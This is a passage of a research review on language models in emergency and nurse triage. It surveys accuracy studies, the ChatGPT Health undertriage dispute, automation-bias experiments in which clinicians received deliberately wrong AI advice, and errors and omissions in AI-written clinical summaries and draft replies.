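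A triage decision can also be judged by what happened to the patient afterwards, but care alters the outcome. If a nurse sends a woman with a severe infection straight to a doctor, who treats her in time to keep her out of intensive care, an analyst who counts intensive care admissions will record the nurse's good decision as overtriage. Admission also depends on whether a bed is free and whether anyone at home can look after the patient. The triage level may also influence which tests a patient gets, and some standards count tests.

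Wong and Wong tried both approaches on the same patients. Besides the nurses' reference levels, they had follow-up information for 226 people. Of these, 130 had a serious course, meaning life-threatening illness, substantial acute treatment or admission. The original triage nurses had put 13 of those 130 in the nonurgent band. The retrieval system put six there and overtriaged about as many of the milder cases as the nurses did.

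How much these misses overlap matters more for a confirmation step than their totals. The significance test that Wong and Wong report is consistent with only one pattern, in which the nurses missed all six patients the system missed, plus seven it caught. A nurse who judged those six patients as her colleagues had would have confirmed all six errors. The evidence comes from one hospital and very few patients, but it is a real example of the overlapping errors that make a second reviewer redundant.

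Wong and Wong also scored these errors with their harm index. It gives 1 point for rating a mild case as urgent, 2 for rating a patient who needed substantial treatment as nonurgent, and 5 for doing the same with a patient who had a life-threatening illness, which neither the nurses nor the model did. The totals were 31 points for the retrieval system, 44 for the nurses and 46 for the plain model. The plain model missed fewer serious cases than the nurses, eight against 13, but its total was higher because it overtriaged 30 mild ones. If each missed serious case counted for 3 points instead of 2, the plain model would have the lower total, 54 points against 57 for the nurses.

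Most of the wider research on machine learning in triage tests predictions against patient outcomes. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies but could pool only four in its meta-analysis, all of adults and predicting critical care or deterioration. The pooled area under the curve was 0.874, which means a tool would give a patient who deteriorates a higher risk score than one who does not about 87% of the time. Results varied a great deal between studies, and the area under the curve in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.92.

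The area under the curve measures how well a tool ranks patients, but a triage nurse needs a cut-off. Ashour and El-Banna modelled what cut-offs might do in practice and projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, but 45 to 120 more false alarms. They stress that these figures depend on assumed thresholds and rates of illness. Their review covers machine learning generally, so it gives no separate error rate for language models.

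### When the model questions the patient

In all of these tests, a nurse or doctor had already taken the patient's history. When the model takes the history itself, it has to get that information from someone who doesn't know which details matter.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people assess medical scenarios with help from a language model but no nurse. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 members of the British public to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ about a scenario, or to use whatever they would normally use at home.

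Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the right action and worse at naming relevant conditions.

Some of the loss came from how participants described their cases to the models. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, though the models nearly always named one when given the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two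 participants described the same bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but the model's advice to one was to seek emergency care and to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only a third of these were correct. Participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones, and many final answers left out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned.

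In nurse intake, a patient using a tablet would face much the same first problem, and if the model then writes a summary, it can leave out more information. The second problem passes to the nurse, who knows far more than a member of the public but may see only the model's conclusion. The participants were also role-playing, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or less coherently. The three models tested are now old.

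Bean and colleagues also ran the experiment with language models as the patients. These simulated patients got better results than the human participants, and their results only weakly predicted the human ones. Developers like simulated conversations because they are cheap and raise no privacy problems. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026), for example, used invented dialogues. A good score on such material is weak evidence of how the same tool would perform with real patients. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) instead used real triage conversations from Korean emergency departments, and found that several models could judge urgency from them with high sensitivity. But the test covered only non-critical patients, and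 the models read the conversations without asking any of the questions.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego limited their chatbot to following medical flowcharts. It picks a flowchart that fits the patient's complaint, then asks the questions on the chart and follows the branches. It picked the correct flowchart about 84% of the time and took the correct step more than 99% of the time. But about 16 in every 100 patients start on the wrong chart, where even correct steps can lead to the wrong advice. At best, about 83 in 100 get both the right chart and the right steps, though a wrong chart may sometimes lead to the right advice by luck.

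This kind of error is hard for a nurse to catch. If the chatbot chose a vomiting chart for the woman with fatigue, nausea and an aching jaw, every question and answer on the nurse's screen would fit that chart. To find the mistake, the nurse would have to question the choice of chart.

### The ChatGPT Health dispute

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. Within days, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested it on 60 written cases (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They submitted each case in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and a remark that might sway the model's judgement, and collected 960 answers in total. Half of the cases had a single correct answer.

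| Correct advice | Answers | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

Press coverage focused on the last row. The study's supplement shows that the 52% comes from two scenarios. ChatGPT Health undertriaged a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in five of 32. The 16 versions mostly didn't change the advice, so the 64 answers are closer to two observations than to 64, as one of the journal's reviewers pointed out. The reviewers prompted the researchers to test four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Pooling the two sets gives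 an undertriage rate of 17%, but that rate depends just as much on which emergencies the researchers chose.

The test shows one way ChatGPT Health can undertriage patients, though it does not establish how often this happens. In the asthma case, the patient had low oxygen and a raised carbon dioxide level, a sign of approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health often mentioned the warning signs but played them down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A busy nurse could easily find that reasoning persuasive.

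Including vital signs and test results cut overtriage from 95% to 34% for patients who could safely stay at home. But all five undertriaged answers for the patient with ketoacidosis came from the version that included them, not the one with symptoms alone. Some of the explanations cited the stable readings as reassuring.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a re-test and critique, objects to the prompt used in the original study. That prompt required one of four letters, told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, and instructed it to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. The critique argues that reducing graded advice to one letter changes what a model does. In open models whose inner workings can be inspected, it found that features tied to medical content were active while the model processed the case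 but inactive when it picked the letter.

Ramaswamy and colleagues accept the forced choice as a limitation. They also argue that their error rates are probably a lower bound, because real consumers would give messier information. That doesn't follow, because a chatbot that can ask questions might recover some of what a messy message leaves out, and this test didn't allow questions. The 52% is therefore a weak estimate of what consumers experience.

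The objection is weaker for hospital triage, because ESI also requires a single number and a model that drafts a level from a finished intake form cannot ask the patient questions either. If a forced choice makes models perform worse, a designer could let the model write its assessment first, then derive the number from it and test whether that helps.

### Diagnosis and urgency

In a study published in *Science* in 2026, a language model and two doctors diagnosed 76 emergency patients from their records. Using the information available at triage, the model named the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 50% and 55% for the doctors. The margin is uncertain because the sample was small, but the result suggests that a model can infer a good deal about a patient's diagnosis from a short triage note.

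This does not mean the model would triage well. A triage nurse must decide how long a patient can safely wait, often before anyone could name the disease. One triage level may cover several diagnoses, and patients with the same diagnosis may need different levels. The nurse can also see and question the patient, while the model and the doctors in this study worked only from existing written records.

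In the conversational tests, models were better at identifying conditions than at choosing the right action. The models Bean and colleagues tested could name a relevant condition in almost every scenario but chose the right action in little more than half. In several of its wrong answers on the diabetic patient, ChatGPT Health correctly suspected ketoacidosis but still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The trade article *LLMs near physician diagnosis but lag in triage* reports the same pattern in ChatGPT-o1, DeepSeek-R1 and other models on short written cases, and adds that structured prompts reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

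### Newer models

Developers have already replaced most of the models in these tests. An earlier comparison, *Triage Performance Across Large Language Models, ChatGPT, and Untrained Doctors*, found kappas of 0.54 for GPT-3.5, 0.67 for GPT-4 and 0.68 for doctors without triage training, measured against professional raters on the Manchester scale. Those figures are now of historical interest only. GPT-5, a later model, scored far lower in Thessaloniki, but on different patients and with a different scale and prompt.

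Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4. They wrote 50 urology cases, which included obvious emergencies, borderline patients and atypical patients with misleading cues. They also checked whether each model gave the same answers when tested again. Given the contrast between textbook emergencies and the asthma case in the Mount Sinai test, the results for atypical patients are the first to check when a vendor reports that a new model has done well.

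## Experiments that give nurses and doctors wrong recommendations

A model that misjudges atypical patients does less harm if the nurse reviewing its draft notices the mistake. Researchers test how often reviewers notice by deliberately putting wrong advice into a tool's output or by using past cases that the tool got wrong. Most participants in these experiments were students or doctors. The largest experiment in nursing tested an early-warning tool for hospital patients, not a language model.

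### Nursing students and an early-warning tool

Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review 10 past intensive care cases. They describe the experiment in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), most of the students were undergraduates, and the task simulated remote monitoring, so participants worked from a screen without seeing the patient. Each case included the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. The display had one of four forms of AI support: none, a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency care, annotations highlighting relevant data, or both.

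Participants rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10, and did well if they rated emergency patients high and the others low. The researchers expressed the AI's effect as the change in concern, as a percentage of the gap between the two groups' average ratings without AI. Suppose, in invented numbers, that unaided participants gave emergency patients an average of 7 and the others 4, a gap of 3 points. A 100% loss would then be a shift of 3 points in the wrong direction. For emergency patients, the average would fall from 7 to 4, the same as unaided participants gave the others.

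Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when they saw the most correct predictions, and 96% to 120% worse when they saw the most misleading ones. In the invented example, concern for the emergency patient would rise from 7 to about 9 with a good prediction and fall to about 4 or lower with a bad one. These percentages measure a shift in concern, not the share of participants who accepted a wrong answer, so they cannot be used as the self-reliance rate in the formula for joint accuracy.

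The losses were nearly twice the gains, but an average could still make the tool look good. The midpoints of the two ranges are a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%. If 19 predictions in 20 were of the most correct kind and one was of the most misleading kind, the average would be a gain of about 52%. It would be negative only if more than a third of predictions were of the most misleading kind. This is only an illustration, since real predictions also fall between the two extremes, but it shows how an average can hide the patients whom the tool puts at risk.

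The tool performed poorly on some cases that participants found easy without it. Participants should have been best placed to catch its errors on these cases, but they misjudged them when shown a misleading prediction. So even if a nurse and a model make mostly different errors when tested separately, the nurse may not catch the model's errors.

Adding the annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, and the annotations alone had an effect similar to the prediction's but weaker. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said that it overwhelmed any effect the annotations had. Participants followed wrong predictions even when the data beside them contradicted them. A screen that shows the patient's own words next to a draft triage level may have the same problem.

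The researchers concluded from follow-up analyses that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and that the cause was neither low effort nor a conscious decision to leave the judgement to the AI. If so, a wish to avoid the work of checking cannot fully explain overreliance. However, effort is hard to judge from ratings on a screen, and the students took part through a course activity. AI Frontiers also reports that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. This experiment provides little evidence on whether that is true of working nurses, who made up less than 3% of participants. It has mainly been used as the basis for the researchers' rules on evaluating such tools.

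### Doctors trained in AI literacy

Training is an obvious safeguard to try, and Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested doctors who had already received AI training. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The model was ChatGPT-4o, according to the registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025).

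Researchers randomly assigned 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, to receive either a large language model's unmodified suggestions on six written cases or a version with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of them. The doctors could consult the suggestions when they wished. Those who received the planted errors reasoned less accurately.

As Sánchez points out, the trial had no group of untrained doctors. Wrong recommendations still affected these doctors after 20 hours of training, but they might have done even worse without it. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a course to make human confirmation safe, though the trial does not show that courses are useless.

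The comparison group also had the model's help, which makes the gap between the groups harder to interpret. If doctors got 60% of cases right alone, 80% with good advice and 60% with bad advice, the two groups would differ by 20 points even though bad advice had not made doctors less accurate than they were alone. Adding a third group without AI would show how much of the gap came from bad advice causing errors and how much from doctors missing the benefit of good advice.

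Making the model optional did not protect the doctors from its wrong recommendations either. Any who did not use it would have reduced the difference between the groups. This result is relevant to hospitals that describe a tool as optional, though a nurse may have less choice if the draft triage level appears automatically.

Other studies suggest that clinicians and students find it hard to judge a model's reliability. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested doctors with an automated system that takes a patient's history and lists possible diagnoses, which is close to nurse intake. Doctors given a trust calibration exercise overestimated the system's accuracy by about 30%, and their diagnoses were no more accurate than the other group's. In a study by Waldock and colleagues, cited in *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher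 feedback model*, medical students trained to evaluate language models identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy. A later trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warning cues instead of training.

### Misleading explanations

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to three groups of 37. The students had finished their foundational courses but had not begun their main clinical rotations. All answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group saw no AI explanations, one saw correct AI-generated explanations, and one saw misleading explanations of similar length and format. The misleading explanations often began with accurate premises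 and drew a false conclusion.

The table uses figures from Solan (2026), *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy*. The third column combines each group's error rate with the share of its errors that matched the wrong option the misleading explanation promoted.

| Group | Right answers | Chose the promoted wrong option | Mean confidence, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 21% | about 20% | 1.42 |
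| Correct explanation | 23% | about 23% | 1.90 |
| Misleading explanation | 9% | about 64% | 1.92 |

Accuracy fell by only 12 percentage points, largely because it was already low. The third column shows the influence more clearly. Students chose the wrong option about three times as often when an explanation argued for it. The effect varied with the explanation. On the most persuasive items, 82% of students chose that option, compared with 18% of the control group. On the less persuasive items, the figures were 42% and 23%.

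Students were about equally confident after correct and misleading explanations. Those given correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but this difference disappeared among those given misleading ones. Low confidence was then no longer a sign of error. If nurses react the same way, asking them to recheck only the drafts they feel unsure about would miss many of the wrong ones.

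The students without explanations scored about as well as they would have by guessing. If each question had five options, guessing would get 20% right, and a quarter of the wrong answers would land on any given wrong option. This group got 21% right, and 25% of its wrong answers were the promoted option. The trial therefore mainly shows how a persuasive text sways people who have little idea of the answer. It is much weaker evidence of whether such a text can make someone give up a judgement they had good reason to hold.

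Correct explanations had almost no effect, which is also odd. Students given misleading explanations chose the promoted option nearly two times in three, yet those given correct explanations still got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. The claim that wrong AI advice harms more than correct advice helps needs to be retested with questions that students can partly answer on their own. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) also note in their editorial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, that the students had no supervision and that the setting was an artificial test.

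Triage nurses know far more than these students, but the Emergency Nurses Association's accuracy figures suggest that even nurses often misjudge which patients are high-risk. A confident explanation for a wrong triage level could have the most influence on those judgments.

### How far experience protects

The best-known evidence on the role of experience is a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. They saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. To build trust, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez reports the results by level of experience.

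| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still in fewer than half of cases.

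Radiologists also miss more cancers when the software doesn't flag them. In a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 10 breast-screening readers in the British health service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The equivalent omission error in triage would be a nurse seeing no red flag on the intake summary and no longer looking for one. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors.

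Doctors resisted wrong advice much better than laypeople did in a study of skin disease published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Its authors include Ghassemi, Xu and Daneshjou, according to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. When laypeople saw a language model's explanations, their diagnostic accuracy rose by about 13% if the AI was right and fell by about 21% if it was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Doctors' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing reason. Clinicians did best when they saw the model's prediction without an explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

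The two results need not conflict. Dratsch and colleagues built up participants' trust in their invented system before introducing errors, and choosing a BI-RADS category involves fine distinctions, whereas doctors may find some skin conditions easier to recognise with confidence. The studies suggest that results from students overstate how often experienced staff would follow wrong advice, but they don't provide a fixed amount by which a hospital could lower the estimate for its own nurses.

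The source of the advice may matter less than the term "automation bias" suggests. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, also in Sánchez's review, doctors received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. If the same is true of triage, a nurse who reads a colleague's wrong urgency level before deciding may also be misled. A fair test of a language model would compare its effect with that of the handover notes it replaces.

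### The missing experiment

A search found no experiment that gave working triage nurses wrong drafts from a language model. Live tests of nurses with AI of any kind are rare. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review of systems that carry out several steps with some independence, found 13 reports that met its criteria for such behaviour, and only two evaluated nurses and AI working together in practice.

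In the closest experiment, reported in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) showed 50 doctors a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The doctors answered questions about triage, risk and treatment, then received advice from GPT-4 and could change their answers. Comparing answers before and after the advice lets researchers measure both reliance rates. But because the advice was whatever GPT-4 produced, the experiment did not test how doctors respond to deliberately chosen dangerous errors, such as calling a heart attack a minor complaint.

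Any estimate of how often triage nurses would confirm a wrong draft is therefore extrapolated from another profession, another task or an older kind of tool.

### How the test conditions affect the results

Wrong suggestions are far more common in these experiments than in real use. They made up 30% of the suggestions for the test mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' study and appeared in half of the cases in one arm of the first Qazi trial. These high error rates exaggerate the loss in average accuracy. With 30% wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study would average about 71% correct. If only 5% were wrong and the radiologists responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the study, they would average about 80%.

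That better average doesn't help the patient whose draft is wrong. Her risk depends on how often nurses accept wrong drafts, and experiments with frequent errors probably understate that rate. People who have just caught one mistake look for the next, while a long run of sound drafts may make them less watchful. Dratsch and colleagues tried to reproduce such a run with 10 correct suggestions, but that is very short compared with months of use.

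Researchers also choose which errors to plant, and these resemble the real problem only if the model could plausibly make them. Teng and colleagues made their explanations either fully right or fully wrong, and acknowledged that this may overstate the effect of real models' output, which is more mixed. Errors that are too crude would understate the effect, because participants would catch them easily.

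Most randomised studies of language models as diagnostic support have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. A written case has no patient to look at or question. At an emergency desk, a nurse might reject a draft triage level of 4 because the patient is grey and sweating, so written cases probably exaggerate overreliance there. They are closer to inbox work, where the nurse has only text. But written cases make the reviewer's job too easy in one respect, because they normally include all the facts needed to reach the right answer, while a model's summary may have left one out.

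Participants in vignette studies have no queue of patients, so they usually have time to think, and they face no consequences for disagreeing with the tool. Both differences probably make them reject wrong advice more often than nurses on a busy shift would. The effect of time pressure is less certain, given Lyell and colleagues' result on interruptions. The lack of consequences could also make participants accept wrong advice more often, because a student who knows that nobody will be hurt may click through the cases. In working clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors copied an intake chatbot's assessments into their notes, though this does not show whether they caught its errors.

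Participants also know that their decisions are being studied, and some will guess that some of the advice is deliberately wrong. This probably makes them more careful, so that the experiments understate overreliance, but the evidence on how much suspicion helps is mixed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students played clinicians sorting invented tissue samples, and they adopted less of the AI's bias when told it could be wrong. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, found no such benefit among medical students making diagnoses.

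Experiments that give wrong advice also tend not to test whether clinicians reject correct advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, reviewed by Sánchez, 50 doctors diagnosed complex cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions, though the trial did not test why they gained so little. A triage nurse who receives a finished draft does not have to write a prompt, but she can still dismiss a correct draft. A design that only makes nurses more suspicious might help them catch more planted errors without benefiting patients.

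Testing software on the errors it naturally makes can show how often it helps and how often it harms. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, junior doctors read children's X-rays with and without a program that detects fractures. The program's output led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%, a net gain of 2.6 percentage points. An X-ray is easier to check than a triage draft, because the doctor can look at the image again.

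## Experiments on reviewing AI-written summaries and draft replies

A nurse can compare a draft acuity level with her own judgement of the patient. A summary or draft reply contains many separate statements. She can look for each one in the patient's answers to see whether it was invented, but if the draft omits something, it contains no statement for her to check.

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, gave GPT-4 doctors' notes with a median length of about 800 words and got back summaries of about 235 words. A reviewer can check for invented facts by reading the summary and looking up whatever seems doubtful, but has to read the full notes to find omissions.

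### Errors in AI-written summaries

Williams and colleagues randomly selected 100 adult visits from a San Francisco emergency department's records. Two trainee emergency doctors compared each summary with the original note and resolved disagreements, with a senior doctor's help when needed. The table shows the share of summaries with at least one error of each kind.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
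| Contradicted the note | 36% | 10% |
| Contained invented information | 64% | 42% |
| Omitted relevant information | 50% | 47% |
| No error of any kind | 10% | 33% |

GPT-4's summaries contained far fewer contradictions and invented facts than its predecessor's but omitted nearly as much. They were also about a third shorter, which may partly explain this, since a shorter text has room for fewer facts. Both models date from 2023, so the percentages are not estimates for a tool a hospital would buy today.

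A senior emergency doctor graded how much harm each GPT-4 error could do, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The mean score was 0.57, but three errors scored 4 or more, meaning that they could cause permanent harm. The worst was a fabricated statement that a patient's vertigo was likely due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. The other two were omissions, one of a stroke alert and one of an eye pressure measurement.

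These grades need some adjustment before anyone applies them to triage. The invented stroke, like about a third of GPT-4's inventions, filled a gap where software had removed words to protect the patient's privacy. A hospital's own notes would not have such gaps. However, the researchers excluded everyone the department admitted to hospital, so the sample lacked many of the patients for whom an omission would be most dangerous. Some of the omitted details would matter a good deal at a triage desk, such as a concern about an overdose of Tylenol (paracetamol).

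In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 10 doctors gave 147 sets of comments on summaries that a newer tool produced inside their record system. They mostly liked the tool, but the problems they found were also more often missing or confusing information than invented information. One invention changed the description of a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe". *OmitEHR* (2026), citing what appears to be the same study, counts 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations.

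Even 46 is probably too low, because doctors could report only the omissions they noticed. *OmitEHR* presents software that learns which facts doctors tend to include in summaries, then flags those missing from a new one. In a blinded review of 25 hospital stays, it found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed. Those were different summaries, and some clinicians may have confirmed trivial facts, but the gap between 5.6 per summary and fewer than one in three summaries suggests that unaided readers miss many omissions. A general-purpose language model may not reliably catch them either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that models evaluating clinical notes also miss omissions.

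*CARE* (2026) cites published error rates ranging from 3–4% in controlled settings to 47% when researchers assess whole visits. Some of this spread could come from whether studies count errors per fact or per summary. If a model has a 4% chance of omitting each of 15 important facts, and the chances are independent, about 46% of its summaries will lack at least one. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 4% error rate for a tool that gives nurses an incomplete summary for almost half of their patients.

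Summaries of spoken conversations have further problems. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* covers calls in which doctors arranged to move people with heart attacks to another hospital. Raters noticed several omissions of test results, history and examination findings. Several times, a summary stated that a patient had received a drug that a doctor on the call had only considered or had ready. Two of 31 summaries listed events in the wrong order. For some patients, the model also used vital signs, or a remark that they were pale or sweating, to infer whether their circulation was stable, which nobody on the call had stated. The raters did not report these inferences as wrong, but a nurse who reads "stable" in a summary may mistake the model's unrequested triage judgement for a colleague's observation.

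People also write incomplete summaries. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) asked 21 emergency doctors to compare one-sentence summaries of 99 patients. For each patient, one summary came from GPT-4o and the other from the treating doctor, and the raters weren't told which was which. On five-point scales, GPT-4o's summaries averaged 4.18 for accuracy and 3.69 for completeness, while the treating doctors' averaged 3.40 and 3.25. The raters preferred GPT-4o's summary in 50 cases and the treating doctor's in 38.

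The comparison somewhat favours the model because the raters saw the same past records as the model, while the treating doctor had also spoken to the patient. True details from that conversation could therefore look unsupported. Even so, an AI summary with omissions may be no worse than the handover note it replaces. None of these studies used triage nurses' notes or patients' own intake answers, and none tested whether a reader who relied on the summary would notice its omissions.

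### Doctors who sent faulty replies

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers notice errors in draft replies. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each doctor worked through 18 patient messages, with an AI-written draft reply to each, and edited the drafts before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

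- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct each of the four errors, and the average doctor missed about two-thirds of them. Only one doctor corrected all four. Five noticed the error in the sick child's case, where the message contained textbook signs of ketoacidosis but the draft replied with general advice about stomach viruses.

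Epocrates reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, which is seven to nine doctors per draft. Since 13 to 15 doctors missed the error in each draft, between four and eight edited the text but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as a sign of careful review would have counted these doctors as careful.

The doctors' opinions of the drafts were not a reliable guide either. In a survey afterwards, 95% called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% considered them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound.

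Two of the four errors were failures to recognise an emergency. Being able to read the patient's message did not protect most of the doctors, just as having the evidence in view did not protect the nursing students to whom Morey and colleagues showed misleading predictions.

The experiment had no comparison group of doctors who answered the same messages without drafts, so it cannot show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis anyway. The sample is also small. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. In addition, no real child was ill. The experiment does show that review by an experienced clinician can let most serious errors through, even in a short session where more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty.

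### Correct facts, wrong urgency

An earlier experiment helps explain which errors reviewers are likely to miss. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, used GPT-4 to create 100 fictional cancer patients with questions for their doctor. According to Mass General Brigham, where several of the researchers worked, six radiation oncologists first wrote their own answers, then edited replies drafted by GPT-4. The model is now old, but two of the findings are still relevant to triage.

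Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* found that doctors' edited replies resembled GPT-4's drafts in length and content more than they resembled replies doctors had written from scratch. It calls this early evidence of anchoring. Doctors often kept the draft's educational material, perhaps because they thought it useful. Nobody had told them whether a person or a model had written the drafts, and in 31% of cases they guessed a person, so excessive faith in machines cannot be the whole explanation. A finished draft also influences its editor by setting the reply's topics in advance.

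The oncologists judged that 7.1% of GPT-4's drafts could put a patient at risk if nobody edited them and 0.6% could lead to death. These drafts mostly had their medical facts right but usually understated the urgency of the situation by not telling the patient to seek care immediately.

Errors about urgency are the worst kind for triage, because urgency is what the nurse has to decide. They are also hard to catch. A nurse could confirm that every sentence of a reply about chemotherapy side effects is true and still send a message that leaves someone with a fever at home overnight, because the draft omits "Go to the emergency department now". She will notice the omission only if she has decided for herself how urgent the patient's message is, and the draft makes it easy to skip that step.

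Chen and colleagues did not show that the oncologists left the dangerous advice in, but the experiment by Biro and colleagues comes closer to showing this.

### A doctor reviews the model's history

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's test of a larger version of the arrangement that hospitals plan for intake. The test used AMIE, Google's research system for interviewing patients and suggesting diagnoses, but restricted it to taking a history by text without giving individual advice. A second program screened each message before the patient saw it and rewrote any that contained a diagnosis or a recommendation. AMIE then wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care doctor read both alongside the full transcript, edited them, and either sent the message or asked for a follow-up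 consultation.

Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor repeated the scenario with AMIE and with clinicians from two comparison groups who worked under the same restrictions. One group was 20 primary care doctors early in their careers, and the other was 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. The 20 reviewing doctors had a median of 12 years' experience and did not know who had taken the history. Other doctors then rated both the original and the edited notes.

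AMIE took more thorough histories than the human groups, covering 64% of the warning symptoms listed for each scenario, compared with their 40% and 52%. Its notes contained false details about as often as theirs. In one case it missed pain in the upper right abdomen and so argued that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. This shows how an omission in the history can affect the reasoning that a reviewer reads.

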